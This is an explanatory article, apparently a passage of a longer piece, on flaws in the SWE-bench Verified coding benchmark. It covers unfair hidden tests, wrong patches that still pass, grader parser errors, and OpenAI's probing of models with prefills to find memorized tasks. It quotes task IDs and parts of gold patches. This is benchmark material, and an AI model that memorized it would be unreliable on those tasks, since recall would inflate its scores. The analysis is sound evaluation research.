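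A stronger model might work out an unstated requirement from conventions in the surrounding code, or guess the most likely name. If so, the task was harder than it should have been but still solvable, and the fair ceiling is above 83.6%. The model might also have memorized the original fix during training, which can push its score past the ceiling without any gain in skill. Scores alone can't show which explanation is correct.

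DeepSeek V4 Pro failed only 18 tasks, all of which reviewers had expected to take an hour or less. It solved all 45 tasks that they had expected to take longer, which suggests that faulty tests, rather than difficulty, still account for some of the failures.

A list of the 82 tasks would help settle the matter, but as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published only its overall findings and a few examples, not its verdict on each task. With the list, researchers could see which of those tasks the newest models pass and check whether the models' patches contain details that nobody could have inferred from the code. They could also recalculate every score on the remaining 418 tasks. The reviewers' ratings from 2024 are public, however, and Aggarwal and Hu used them to test their judges.

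## Why did the human review of 2024 miss these flaws?

OpenAI had warned its reviewers about the fault it later found in `pylint-4551`. Its *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, the form that reviewers filled in for each task, describes the most common problem as a test that relies on a new function, variable name or error message that the issue doesn't mention. Three people checked `pylint-4551` using this form, and all three approved it.

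### How the review worked

OpenAI's engineers first rated 50 tasks carefully and used them to test applicants. They hired 93 Python developers, who reviewed 1,699 tasks chosen at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task separately, for a total of 5,097 reviews. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to automate such reviews, estimates that the work took about 2,265 hours, or 27 minutes per review.

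For each task, the reviewer had to:

1. Open the original pull request, which includes the developer's fix, and get to know the relevant code.
2. Read the issue, without following its links or reading the discussion below it, and rate how clear it is.
3. Study the gold patch and the hidden tests, and rate whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution.
4. Estimate how long the fix would take, report any other serious problem, and give a confidence score from 1 to 5.

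Both main ratings ran from 0 to 3, and reviewers had to explain each one in at least 100 characters.

| Rating | Issue description | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear about what a solution must do | Cover all possible solutions |
| 1 | Has gaps, but also a sensible interpretation | Cover most correct solutions but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague about what a solution would look like | May miss perfectly reasonable solutions |
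| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad, or about something else |

OpenAI kept the worst of the three ratings on each scale, because a reviewer can easily overlook a problem. It removed every task with a 2 or a 3 on either scale, and every task in which a reviewer had reported another serious problem. The form had no separate question about tests that accept wrong solutions, so reviewers could only report those as "other" problems.

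### What the review removed

At least one reviewer objected to the description in 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in total, so at least four in five tasks with an unclear description must also have had tests that a reviewer considered unfair. A vague request leaves more decisions to the developer, whose tests then fail solutions that make different choices.

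One task that fails this rule is `scikit-learn-14520`, whose test requires the exact wording of a warning. This task is weak evidence of how alert the reviewers were, though, because OpenAI's instructions to them used it as an example of a 2 for the description and a 3 for the tests.

OpenAI expected its rule to remove too many tasks rather than too few, and accepted this to get a reliable benchmark. AI judges have since supported the reviewers' objections more than their approvals. Aggarwal and Hu tried their judges on 67 tasks that all three reviewers had rejected only because of the tests, and the judges agreed on 65. The same judges flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified, which the reviewers had approved.

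### Later checks of the 2024 ratings

OpenAI published the individual ratings, and *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a paper from Zhejiang University, uses them to measure how well AI models can review tasks. The researchers kept only the tasks on which all three reviewers had reached the same verdict. Two of the researchers then reread these tasks and removed any whose approved tests require an exact error message that the issue doesn't give, along with the few on which they could not agree.

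OpenAI's percentages imply that all three reviewers had approved the tests of about 660 tasks, some of which are not in Verified. The researchers removed 22% of these, leaving 512. They looked for only one kind of unfair test, so the full error rate could be higher, but they may also have been too strict. One of their examples is a Django test that expects a message ending in `invalid int value: 'twelve'`. Python's standard library generates that message, so a natural fix would produce it without the programmer choosing the wording.

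The reviewers had the information they needed to spot the fault in both of OpenAI's later examples. Both are in Verified, so under the removal rule all three reviewers must have given them a 0 or a 1 on both scales. For `pylint-4551`, the tests should have received at least a 2 under the instructions, because a fix without a function called `get_annotation` is not unusual. For `sympy-18199`, the pull request lists three issues, while the task description covers one. OpenAI had asked reviewers to open the pull request and check that the tests cover nothing unrelated to the issue.

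### Judging a test without a failed attempt

When the host of Latent Space suggested that OpenAI could have caught all of these flaws in 2024, Watkins answered that flaws are easier to find when a reviewer can see a model's attempt. The 2024 reviewers had no attempts to look at. A reviewer who had a working patch for `pylint-4551` and the import error it causes would need only a minute or two to find the flaw.

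The order of the steps may have made the flaws harder to notice. Reviewers looked at the developer's fix before they rated anything, and someone who has just read a function called `get_annotation` may find the name obvious. For its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI changed its method and had engineers form their own judgment before looking at an automated analysis or a record of a model's attempt.

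The lack of failed attempts can't be the whole explanation. Aggarwal and Hu's judges had no failed patches either, and still found many of these faults. The developer's fix didn't mislead the judges either. When the researchers added it to the material for 138 tasks, five verdicts changed, compared with six when they reran the same test. But these judges are AI models, and a person who has seen one solution may find it harder to think of another.

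### Reviewers who did not know the projects

OpenAI didn't require reviewers to know the projects beforehand, although it gave them time to study the code. Reviewers needed that knowledge to judge which other fixes would be reasonable. In `django-16667`, for example, a date field crashes when someone submits an extremely large year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly the text "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu point out that Django already handles other invalid dates in this field by returning whatever the user submitted. A fix that does the same stops the crash but fails the test. A Django developer would probably think of that alternative, but a newcomer might assume the original fix was the only sensible one.

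Oliva and colleagues found the job difficult when they applied OpenAI's rating scales to 840 tasks from another collection, SWE-Gym. Their seven reviewers were all software engineering researchers with at least three years of professional experience. They spent about 882 hours on the work over seven weeks, and often needed up to two hours to get used to a new project. They agreed least about tests in the week they reviewed SQLGlot, a tool that translates between database languages, because they lacked the background knowledge to judge them.

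The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. By convention, an alpha below about 0.67 means the ratings are unreliable. The researchers' own weekly figures never reached that level, and OpenAI's reviewers reached only 0.41 for tests and 0.24 for descriptions. Oliva and colleagues concluded that large-scale manual review of tasks is impractical without people who actively contribute to each project.

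OpenAI removed a task if even one reviewer objected, so the reviewers didn't have to agree. But when reviewers disagree this often, many flaws must be visible to only one or two of the three, and all three probably miss others.

### What a rating of 1 allowed

Some tasks could pass the 2024 review and fail a later one without anyone making a mistake. OpenAI kept tasks with a rating of 1, which allowed tests to reject unusual solutions. Aggarwal and Hu's judges were stricter and flagged a task even when most developers would make the choice its tests expect. Many of their 78 milder cases may meet OpenAI's standard but not the stricter one.

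This explains much less of OpenAI's own result. Its 2026 audit counted only faults that made a task extremely difficult or impossible, and the 2024 reviewers should have given such a task a 2 or a 3.

### Why three reviewers were not enough

Even a strict rule can leave many flawed tasks behind, as a calculation with assumed numbers shows. Suppose that half of the 1,699 tasks are flawed, that each reviewer misses a flaw 47% of the time, and that each reviewer wrongly objects to a sound task 20% of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another reviewer more likely to make the same one. These assumed rates were chosen to give a result close to the real one.

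A flawed task survives only if all three reviewers miss the flaw, with probability 0.47³, or about 10%. A sound task survives if none of them objects, with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. At these rates, 88 of roughly 850 flawed tasks and 435 of 850 sound ones would survive. OpenAI would remove 69% of all the tasks, and 17% of those it kept would still be flawed. OpenAI actually removed 68.3%, and according to the 2026 audit, at least 16.4% of the tasks it kept were flawed.

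The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of reviewers.

| Reviewers per task | Tasks kept | Flawed share of tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,079 | 37% |
| 2 | 731 | 26% |
| 3 | 523 | 17% |
| 6 | 232 | 4% |

Glaese told Latent Space that three reviews per task had been necessary and that "maybe we should have done more". In this example, six reviewers would remove nearly all the flawed tasks, but each extra reviewer also rejects some sound ones, so fewer than half of the 500 tasks OpenAI wanted would remain. OpenAI would also have needed someone to check the reviewers' objections, as a second team did in the 2026 audit.

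More reviewers would also have helped less than the table suggests, because reviewers' errors are not independent. All the reviewers had the same instructions and training, looked at the same developer's fix and had no failed attempt to examine. A flaw that is hard for one reviewer to see is probably hard for the others too.

The published ratings support this. Suppose that 22% of the tasks with unanimously approved tests were in fact flawed, as the Zhejiang paper implies. If every flaw were equally easy to miss and reviewers erred independently, all three reviewers would object to the tests of at most 9% of the 1,699 tasks, whatever the error rates and the overall share of flawed tasks. If only half of the tasks that the Zhejiang researchers removed were really flawed, the limit would be about 14%. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that all three objected in 321 tasks, or 19%. Some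 flaws must therefore have been obvious to almost every reviewer, and the flaws that ended up in Verified were ones that almost every reviewer would miss.

### Did OpenAI's preference for long tasks matter?

About 539 tasks passed the review. To cut these to 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that reviewers expected to take more than an hour and chose the rest at random. Long tasks are more likely to have unfair tests, so this choice could in principle have added flawed tasks to the benchmark.

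Favoring long tasks in the selection made almost no difference to the number of flawed tasks. Verified contains 45 long tasks. If these were all the long tasks that survived the review, a purely random draw would have included about 42 of them. Even if 58% of long tasks were flawed, the rate at which Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged them, the three extra tasks would add only one or two flawed ones.

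The review had already removed most of the long tasks. Of the original 1,699 tasks, 377 (about 22%) were estimated to take over an hour, and only 12% of those ended up in Verified, compared with around 37% of the shorter tasks. The reviewers were evidently much stricter with long tasks, but still let through a larger share of flawed ones.

### Why the flaws became visible later

The flaws did little harm when models were weak. In August 2024, GPT-4o failed 334 of the 500 tasks. If it failed all 82 tasks that OpenAI later found faulty, those tasks made up only about a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80% fails 100 tasks, and if it fails the same 82, they make up 82% of its failures. Real models pass some of the faulty tasks, so the true shares are lower, but they still rise as models solve more of the fair tasks.

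In June 2025, partway through this process, Brand and Denain found 85 tasks in the benchmark that none of five leading systems had solved. They examined 40 and judged 14 (35%) invalid by a deliberately strict standard. Eight months later, OpenAI's figure for its own selection of difficult tasks was 59.4%. Because the selections differ, the two figures are only roughly comparable.

Glaese defended Verified as a very strong benchmark for its time. She said that many benchmarks are useful while models solve perhaps 20% of the tasks, but that small gains lose their meaning once scores are very high. Early results support her defense of Verified. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified, which implies that it solved only about 11% of the tasks outside Verified. Part of the difference comes from Verified's larger share of short tasks. But OpenAI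 found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed many tasks that no model could fairly solve. In February 2026, OpenAI still called Verified a big improvement on the original, and said that finding the remaining problems had taken several large rounds of human review.

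## Do the tests also pass wrong solutions?

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble solving, so it could not measure how often the tests accept code that doesn't solve the problem. Finding these *false accepts* requires examining solutions that passed. Researchers have done this several times since 2024 and found wrong solutions each time.

### How a wrong fix passes

In `sympy-22714`, a task in Verified, a user who had turned off automatic evaluation could not create a point with the coordinates (1, 2). Sympy does not allow points with imaginary coordinates (multiples of the square root of −1), and with evaluation off, its check for them blocked ordinary points too. The developer corrected the check. An AI coding agent called CodeStory instead made sympy skip the check whenever evaluation is off. That solves the user's problem and passes the hidden tests, but sympy then also accepts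 points with imaginary coordinates.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, exposed the error with a test that tries to create such a point. The developer's tests didn't include a test like this because they only had to confirm that the developer's own fix worked. OpenAI gave the same reason for overly strict tests in July 2026.

The grader also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss bugs that the project's other tests would catch. In `django-13279`, CodeStory's patch changed how Django encodes visitors' session data. The patch passed the grader's tests but failed an existing test in another file that checks whether Django can decode that data.

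A third cause was a fault in the parser, the part of the grading software that reads the log after a test run to see which tests passed. The log entries for some Django tests take up two lines, and the parser mistook a description such as "Tests altering of the primary key." for the name of a test. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found errors of this kind in the test lists of 271 Verified tasks. With a corrected parser, 79 patches that had counted as passing turned out to fail.

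### How many accepted fixes are wrong

In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues made an early attempt to count wrong patches that pass the tests. They took 251 patches that had passed the original SWE-bench tests and compared them by hand with the developers' fixes. All the patches came from one agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4. They judged that 31.08% had passed because of weak tests. In a 2025 thesis on the same work, Aleithan lowered this figure to 24.70%, which suggests how much such judgments can vary.

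Wang, Pradel and Liu first ran all of each project's tests on 877 accepted patches from three agents that had scored between 53.0% and 62.2% on Verified. After ignoring failures that concerned only coding style and discarding tests that gave inconsistent results, they found 68 patches that failed at least one test that the gold patch passed.

To find errors that no existing test covers, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write tests that would pass with the agent's patch and fail with the gold patch, or the other way round. It succeeded for 260 of the 877 patches. A patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They found 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because neither the issue nor the project's code made clear what the program should do. One of the 51 fixes a crash that occurred when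 users saved charts in the plotting library matplotlib, but a reloaded chart loses its link to the surface it was drawn on. The gold patch keeps that link, but the issue doesn't mention it.

At the same rate, about 74 of all 260 patches would be wrong. Another 23 patches failed the projects' own tests but did not show up in this comparison, which brings the total to about 97 wrong patches, or 11% of the 877. Wang, Pradel and Liu put the resulting inflation at 6.4 percentage points in the body of their paper and 6.2 in the abstract. Because the sample included only 77 patches, the inflation could be roughly five to eight points, even if all the undecided patches are acceptable. If all the undecided patches were wrong, it would be about 18 points.

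Other researchers have tried to repair the benchmark by adding tests. *UTBoost* used GPT-4o to write new tests, and two of the researchers reviewed cases where an agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results. They found 26 Verified tasks with insufficient tests.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which shares its first author, Boxi Yu, with the earlier paper, went much further. GPT-5 first writes tests for lines of code that the fix affects but the old tests never run. It then writes deliberately flawed versions of the gold patch that still pass the existing tests. Three models vote on whether each version behaves differently from the gold patch, and GPT-5 writes new tests to catch those that do.

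The table gives the results. For *SWE-Bench+*, the points lost are those due to weak tests alone, with the thesis's revised figures in brackets.

| Study | Benchmark | Accepted patches from | Wrong or suspect | Points lost | Positions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench+* | Original SWE-bench | 1 agent | 31% (25%) | 3.4 (2.7) | – |
| *UTBoost* | SWE-bench Lite | 44 agents | 176 patches | 2.0 for the leader | 18 of 44 |
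| *UTBoost* | Verified | 45 agents | 169 patches | 1.4 for the leader | 11 of 45 |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu, all project tests | Verified | 3 agents | 7.8% | 4.5 on average | None |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu, full estimate | Verified | 3 agents | 11% | 6.4 on average | – |
| *SWE-ABS* | Verified | 30 agents | 19.8% | 14.6 on average | 30 of 30 |

The *UTBoost* figures include the parser errors. On Verified, they moved the leader from 55.0% to 53.6%, level with the agent in second place.

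The results of *UTBoost* and *SWE-ABS* differ mostly because of how hard the researchers looked for errors, not because of the agents. On the same 11,041 accepted patches, *UTBoost*'s tests rejected 105 and *SWE-ABS*'s rejected 2,184. The leader in *SWE-ABS* fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The changes in ranking are less striking than they look, because the top five started within 2.4 points of one another and chance alone could account for much of their original order.

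### Answers the agent could find

*SWE-Bench+* is better known for finding that the issue text or the comments below it gave away the solution for 32.67% of the 251 patches. A user who reports a bug sometimes suggests the line of code that would fix it. An agent that copies the suggestion may produce a correct patch, so this is not a false accept, but the task then measures very little skill. Solutions in the comments matter less because an agent may not see them.

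Aleithan and colleagues removed the leaked solutions and the patches that had passed weak tests, and reported that the agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. The lower score is 4.58% in the thesis. Both figures slightly overstate the fall. A score of 12.47% on 2,294 tasks means that 286 patches passed, but only 251 were in the sample, and the lower scores count only the sound patches among those. About 1.5 points of the fall therefore come from the 35 missing patches, not from leaks or weak tests.

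The 2024 human review did not solve this problem. Aleithan and colleagues found that 33.04% of the agent's accepted patches on Verified had a leaked solution, almost the same share as on the older set. The agent's score on Verified fell from 22.4% to 10.0%. OpenAI had asked its reviewers whether each issue made clear what a solution must do, and an issue that includes the solution meets that standard.

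The agent's copy of the project can also contain answers if it includes a record of later changes. Song (2026) notes in *Cross-Context Verification* that SWE-bench had this weakness, and deleted the later history before running any tests.

### Working code that maintainers would refuse

Code can do everything the issue asks and still be unfit for the project, for example because it is verbose or ignores the project's conventions. To measure this, METR had four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 Verified tasks. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

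Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the gold patches, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that 100% means maintainers accepted the model's patches as often as the human ones. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24.2 points lower than the test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests.

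This gap is much larger than the 6.4 points that Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated, but it measures something else. Maintainers could refuse a patch because it did not fix the issue, broke other code or was of poor quality. Only the first two reasons mean the code is functionally wrong. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the benchmark's tests do not measure.

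How capable a model seems depends heavily on the standard used to judge its solutions. METR estimated how long a task would take a human if Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate was about 50 minutes when a solution had to pass the tests and about eight minutes when maintainers had to accept it. Both figures are rough because Verified has few long tasks.

The models were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually respond to criticism. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The maintainers were also lenient in not requiring the models to write their own tests. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. In a check of 27 issues, it found one where valid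 patches had failed the tests. Newer models may do better, as the study was published in March 2026 and included no models from that year.

### What false accepts mean for a score of 80%

A model that scores 80% has 400 accepted patches. If 11% of them are wrong, it has solved 356 tasks, or 71%. At the higher rate in *SWE-ABS*, it has solved about 321, or 64%. Neither figure reliably corrects a particular model's score. The 11% comes from agents that scored at most 62.2%, and the tasks that only later models solve may have better or worse tests.

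Tests can also reject correct patches, which makes a model's score too low. If 44 of the 400 accepted patches are wrong and 44 of the 100 rejected ones are correct, the model's true score is still 80%. Given how many unfair tests OpenAI found, some of the errors probably cancel out. But they may not cancel equally for every model, so a small lead may come from the tests missing more of that model's mistakes.

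Making tests stricter to catch wrong patches can also cause them to reject more correct ones. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that extra tests can never raise the score of a fixed set of patches, because a patch has to pass every test. A lower score therefore does not show whether the new tests caught real errors or rejected correct code.

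The expected result usually comes from the gold patch, which includes choices nobody asked for. In `django-10973`, the requested change is for Django to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The gold patch also converts the password to text. *SWE-ABS* counts 25 accepted patches as wrong because they omit this conversion and would fail if the password were stored as a number. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so a developer could reasonably dispute that verdict.

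Yu, Cao and colleagues checked the new tests for all 500 tasks for this risk and corrected those for 53 tasks, which were tied to the gold patch. The corrected tests still rejected at least one patch that had passed before in 45 of those 53 tasks, compared with 206 of the other 447. The 53 tasks are 11% of the benchmark but account for 23% of the rejected patches, which suggests that some of their tests may still be too narrow. Without those tasks, the average drop is 11.2 points instead of 14.6. The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, but they had no category for correct patches, so this does not show how many rejections were fair.

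AI-written tests that reject more wrong solutions often reject more correct ones too. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 tasks from three other benchmarks and ran them on patches that the official tests had already graded. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepted 76.5% of the correct ones.

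Checking each new test against several solutions, instead of the gold patch alone, can limit the damage. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes this approach for SWE-Gym. The researchers had models from two families look for wrong patches among those that had passed, and turned the confirmed errors into new tests. They kept a test only if it accepted the gold patch and every other patch that the models had not judged wrong. This produced 493 new tests for 143 tasks. However, the check protects a correct alternative only if the models recognize it as correct. When two of the researchers reviewed 15 patches that the models had judged wrong, one agreed with the models on 10 and the other on 12.

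## What shows that models had memorized tasks and solutions?

A model can pass a task by reproducing a fix that it saw in training. OpenAI began to suspect this when GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and solved 31 tasks (6.2% of the benchmark) that the company's researchers had judged almost impossible. To pass one of them, a model has to guess an unstated requirement or already know it. The researchers checked GPT-5.2's *chain of thought*, the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers, and found a reference to a feature from a later version of Django. Mia Glaese told Latent Space that this led to a wider investigation of models from OpenAI and its competitors.

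The 31 tasks are not strong evidence by themselves. OpenAI has described only one of them and has not said whether all 31 are among the 82 that its audit found faulty. A model stronger than o3 may also work out more from the surrounding code.

### A parameter from a later version of Django

The task that OpenAI describes, `django-14725`, concerns *formsets*, which let a web page show several forms at once, such as one for each record in a database. In *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, Graham requested a feature for developers who wanted visitors to edit existing records without being able to add new ones. Many developers tried to do this by telling Django to show no blank forms, but a visitor could still add forms with JavaScript or send extra data directly.

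The developers' fix added `edit_only`, a parameter (a named setting that a programmer passes to a function). The hidden tests use this name, so a patch that does the same job under another name fails. GPT-5.2's notes include the phrase "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". The model then reasoned that the copy of Django it was working on might predate the parameter and that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

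OpenAI says the model correctly placed the parameter in Django 4.1 and knew the release notes. The published lines are less definite, because they give two possible versions and don't mention release notes. But Django's 4.1 release notes do announce `edit_only`, and the model couldn't have learned from Graham's request which future version would add it.

Olivia Watkins of OpenAI said a model would find this test "pretty impossible to pass" without such knowledge. That is probably too strong, because Graham's request includes the phrase "edit only", in quotation marks. Mathias Rav (2016) proposed the name `can_create` in a mailing-list message about the same request. Three years later, Parth Patil took over the work and chose `edit_only`, according to the blog post *GSoC Task 6* (2019). The developer who finished the work built on Patil's patch and kept the name. According to Django's record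 of the discussion, after the project accepted the fix, another contributor suggested `can_add`, which would have matched Django's other settings.

The test is unfair, since at least two other names were reasonable. But Patil came up with the name `edit_only` before any version of Django contained it, and a model could have done the same. The reference to version numbers is therefore better evidence of memorization than GPT-5.2's passing the test.

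### What a model might remember

An experienced Django developer in 2026 would also know about `edit_only`, and companies want coding models to have this kind of ordinary expertise. It spoils this task only because the model works on an old copy of Django and is graded on what the developers did next. GPT-5.2 could have learned the name from Django's documentation without seeing the pull request or the benchmark.

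Memory of the original fix is more specific. A model that trained on the pull request may have seen the exact lines the developer added and removed. Memory of the benchmark item is more specific still, because it covers the task as SWE-bench published it, including its ID, description, gold patch and list of tests.

It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it saw the original fix on GitHub or the benchmark item, because SWE-bench copied nearly everything in the item from GitHub. Even the ID is mostly copied. The full ID of `django-11451` is `django__django-11451`, and Django's records show that 11451 is the pull request number. A model would give clear evidence of having seen the benchmark if it reproduced something that exists nowhere else, such as the lists of FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS tests. Watkins said that models had in some cases produced task IDs, whose double underscore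 is a SWE-bench convention, but OpenAI did not publish an example.

### How OpenAI questioned the models

To look for memorization across the benchmark, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each of the 500 tasks. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, so it could detect memorized details in their answers.

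It had 15 turns to draw out such details. It could change its question, the general instructions the model received beforehand, and the *prefill*, a few opening words of the model's reply that the tester writes and the model continues. A prefill such as "Let me be precise about the wording" steers a model away from replying that it can't remember.

After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the answer contained and graded the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could then adjust its approach. Because GPT-5 had the solution and might give it away, a second judge checked each "strong" case for hints that revealed too much. Finally, OpenAI's researchers read the cases they planned to publish.

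OpenAI chose the three models to exclude reasoning models. It doesn't explain why, but a model that reasons at length can work out a short fix it has never seen, and that fix would look memorized.

OpenAI published one transcript for each model.

| Model | Task | What the prompt gave the model | OpenAI's description of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | `django-11451` | Task ID and most of the issue's title | "the exact gold patch" |
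| Claude Opus 4.5 | `astropy-13236` | Task ID, the purpose of the change, and the fact that a comment stood above the changed code | "the exact 4-line functional change" |
| Gemini 3 Flash | `django-11099` | Task ID | "verbatim details" of the description and gold patch |

### GPT-5.2 and the misplaced check

Django's `authenticate()` function checks a user's login details. When a program called it without a username, Django searched the database for a user with no name, who can't exist, and then ran an unnecessary password calculation that is slow by design. The gold patch makes the function stop early if `username is None or password is None`.

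GPT-5.2 gave the right file, the right function and exactly this condition. The hint in the prompt mentioned only the username, so the password part of the condition is the best evidence of memorization.

However, GPT-5.2's answer differs from the gold patch in when it checks for missing login details. Some websites identify users by another field, such as an email address, so `username` may be empty until Django fills it in from that field. The gold patch checks after this step, but GPT-5.2's patch checks before it and would reject a valid login whenever a program supplies the email address under its own field name. GPT-5.2 labeled the patch "approximate, from memory" and placed the change at the top of the file instead of around line 40, where it belongs.

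The condition also appears in the original request, *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, where Augustin proposed the same two lines of code and showed the step that has to come before them. A model attempting this task is given the request, so it can read the solution there. GPT-5.2 was probably trained on the request, the fix or a later copy of Django, but the transcript doesn't show which. The misplaced check suggests that it had memorized the idea of the change better than the text.

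### Claude Opus 4.5 and the deleted code

Astropy is a Python library for astronomers. Its tables used to convert arrays whose entries have several named fields into a special type. The developers decided that this conversion was no longer necessary, and the gold patch only deletes the lines responsible for it, which are two lines of comment, four lines of code and a blank line.

Opus 4.5 quoted all six lines of text correctly and named the file and function that contained them. It could hardly have reconstructed the comment word for word without having seen it. But OpenAI says the pull request "introduced" the four lines of code, when it actually removed them. They were already in Astropy, so anyone with a copy of the old version had them.

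The GitHub issue also quotes these lines. A copy of it on Lightrun's website, *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin*, includes both the comment and the code. A model that attempts the task therefore receives the lines twice, in the issue and in the project. Opus 4.5 had memorized part of the question, which is different from memorizing the answer.

The transcript is much weaker evidence that Opus 4.5 remembered the fix. The issue proposed adding a warning first and deleting the code in a later version, so a model that knew the pull request should know whether it added the warning or deleted the code. Opus 4.5 wrote that the pull request "removed/changed" the lines to stop the conversion, but GPT-5 had already mentioned in its question that the change stopped the conversion.

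### Gemini 3 Flash and the username pattern

Django checks usernames against a *regular expression*, a pattern that text has to match. The old pattern ended in `$`, which in Python matches at the end of the text but also just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended with a line break. The gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

GPT-5 gave Gemini the task ID and asked for the exact description and patch. Gemini returned a description with a slightly wrong title, and only the first of its three sentences matches Grosse's request, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. The request is several times longer and explains the quirk in how Python treats `$`.

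Gemini's patch is far more accurate. Apart from two blank lines, both changed sections match the gold patch line for line, and Gemini correctly placed them at lines 7 and 17 of the file. Like the developers, Gemini kept the original `^` at the start of the new pattern, `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`. It could not have taken this pattern from Grosse, who suggested `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`.

Gemini had most likely seen the pull request, another copy of that change, or the benchmark item, because the old pattern, the new pattern and the line positions appear together only in a record of the change. A later version of Django would also contain the new pattern, but Gemini reproduced an error message that allows only "English letters". The message in Django 4.2 is worded differently, so Gemini's source was an older file or the fix itself.

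Gemini's supposed description suggests that it had not memorized the whole benchmark item. It gives the required pattern as `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, which was the developers' choice rather than Grosse's, as if Gemini had worked backwards from the fix. But a model can memorize one part of a document better than another, and Gemini did connect the ID to the right change. No model could do that by skill alone, so this transcript is the strongest evidence of the three.

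### How answers leak without anyone cheating

A model can memorize tasks and solutions even if its developer doesn't deliberately train it on the benchmark. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.2 partly on publicly available internet data, and all 12 SWE-bench projects are public.

Benchmark publishers often add a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters that lets AI developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. Glaese said OpenAI usually does this for the evaluations it publishes. But Django's code and the discussions of its bugs on GitHub have no canary string, because the people who wrote them weren't writing a benchmark.

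A model could have learned the name `edit_only` from several sources. By 2019 it was in Patil's patch and in a blog post that shows the code, and it later appeared in Django's release notes, documentation and source code. Removing every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would leave all of these in place. Removing everything about Django would leave the model without information about a widely used tool. Excluding only GitHub would not be enough either, because sites such as Lightrun copy issues, including the code quoted in them.

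Because SWE-bench is popular, many people write about it and quote its tasks, which creates more copies. OpenAI's announcement includes the gold patches for three tasks.

OpenAI recommends that authors password-protect new benchmarks, and that AI developers filter strictly for canary strings and run extra contamination tests when a benchmark contains publicly crawled data. These steps may protect future benchmarks, but they can't make fixes private again after years of being public.

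### What the transcripts leave open

In all three published tasks, the issue already contains the fix or something close to it. Augustin's request includes the condition, the Astropy issue quotes the code to delete, and Grosse's pattern does the same job as the developers' version. The transcripts are good evidence that the models had seen this material, but they do not show that having seen it helped them in the test. `edit_only` is the only one of OpenAI's published examples in which a model remembered information missing from the task description.

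This objection doesn't defeat OpenAI's main claim, because OpenAI says only that each model could reproduce either the gold patch or specific wording from the description for "certain tasks". Latent Space goes further in its summary and says that all the leading models could do this from the task ID alone. Only the Gemini transcript supports that stronger claim.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how common such cases are. With 500 tasks, three models and 15 turns, the probe could produce up to 22,500 answers, and OpenAI published three of them. OpenAI didn't say how many "strong" cases it found for any model, and its July 2026 post doesn't either, so the models might have memorized ten tasks or several hundred.

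The probe also can't show which company's model is the most contaminated. OpenAI acknowledges that the three models probably differ considerably in ability, and a more capable model may remember more or guess better from the same hint. The hints differed too, because GPT-5 adapted its questions as it went.

The results would be easier to interpret if OpenAI had also run the probe on fixes written after the models' training ended, as a baseline for how often the judges report strong contamination when the models can't have memorized the fix. The closest comparison it offers is with SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found rarer and milder cases. This suggests that the judges were not just mistaking good guesses for memories, although Pro's fixes are longer and so harder to guess.

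The probe can also miss memorization, because a model may refuse to recite code or may need a cue that GPT-5 never tried. Researchers have therefore also looked for indirect signs. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), for example, looks for unusually high results on tasks that probably overlap with a model's training data.

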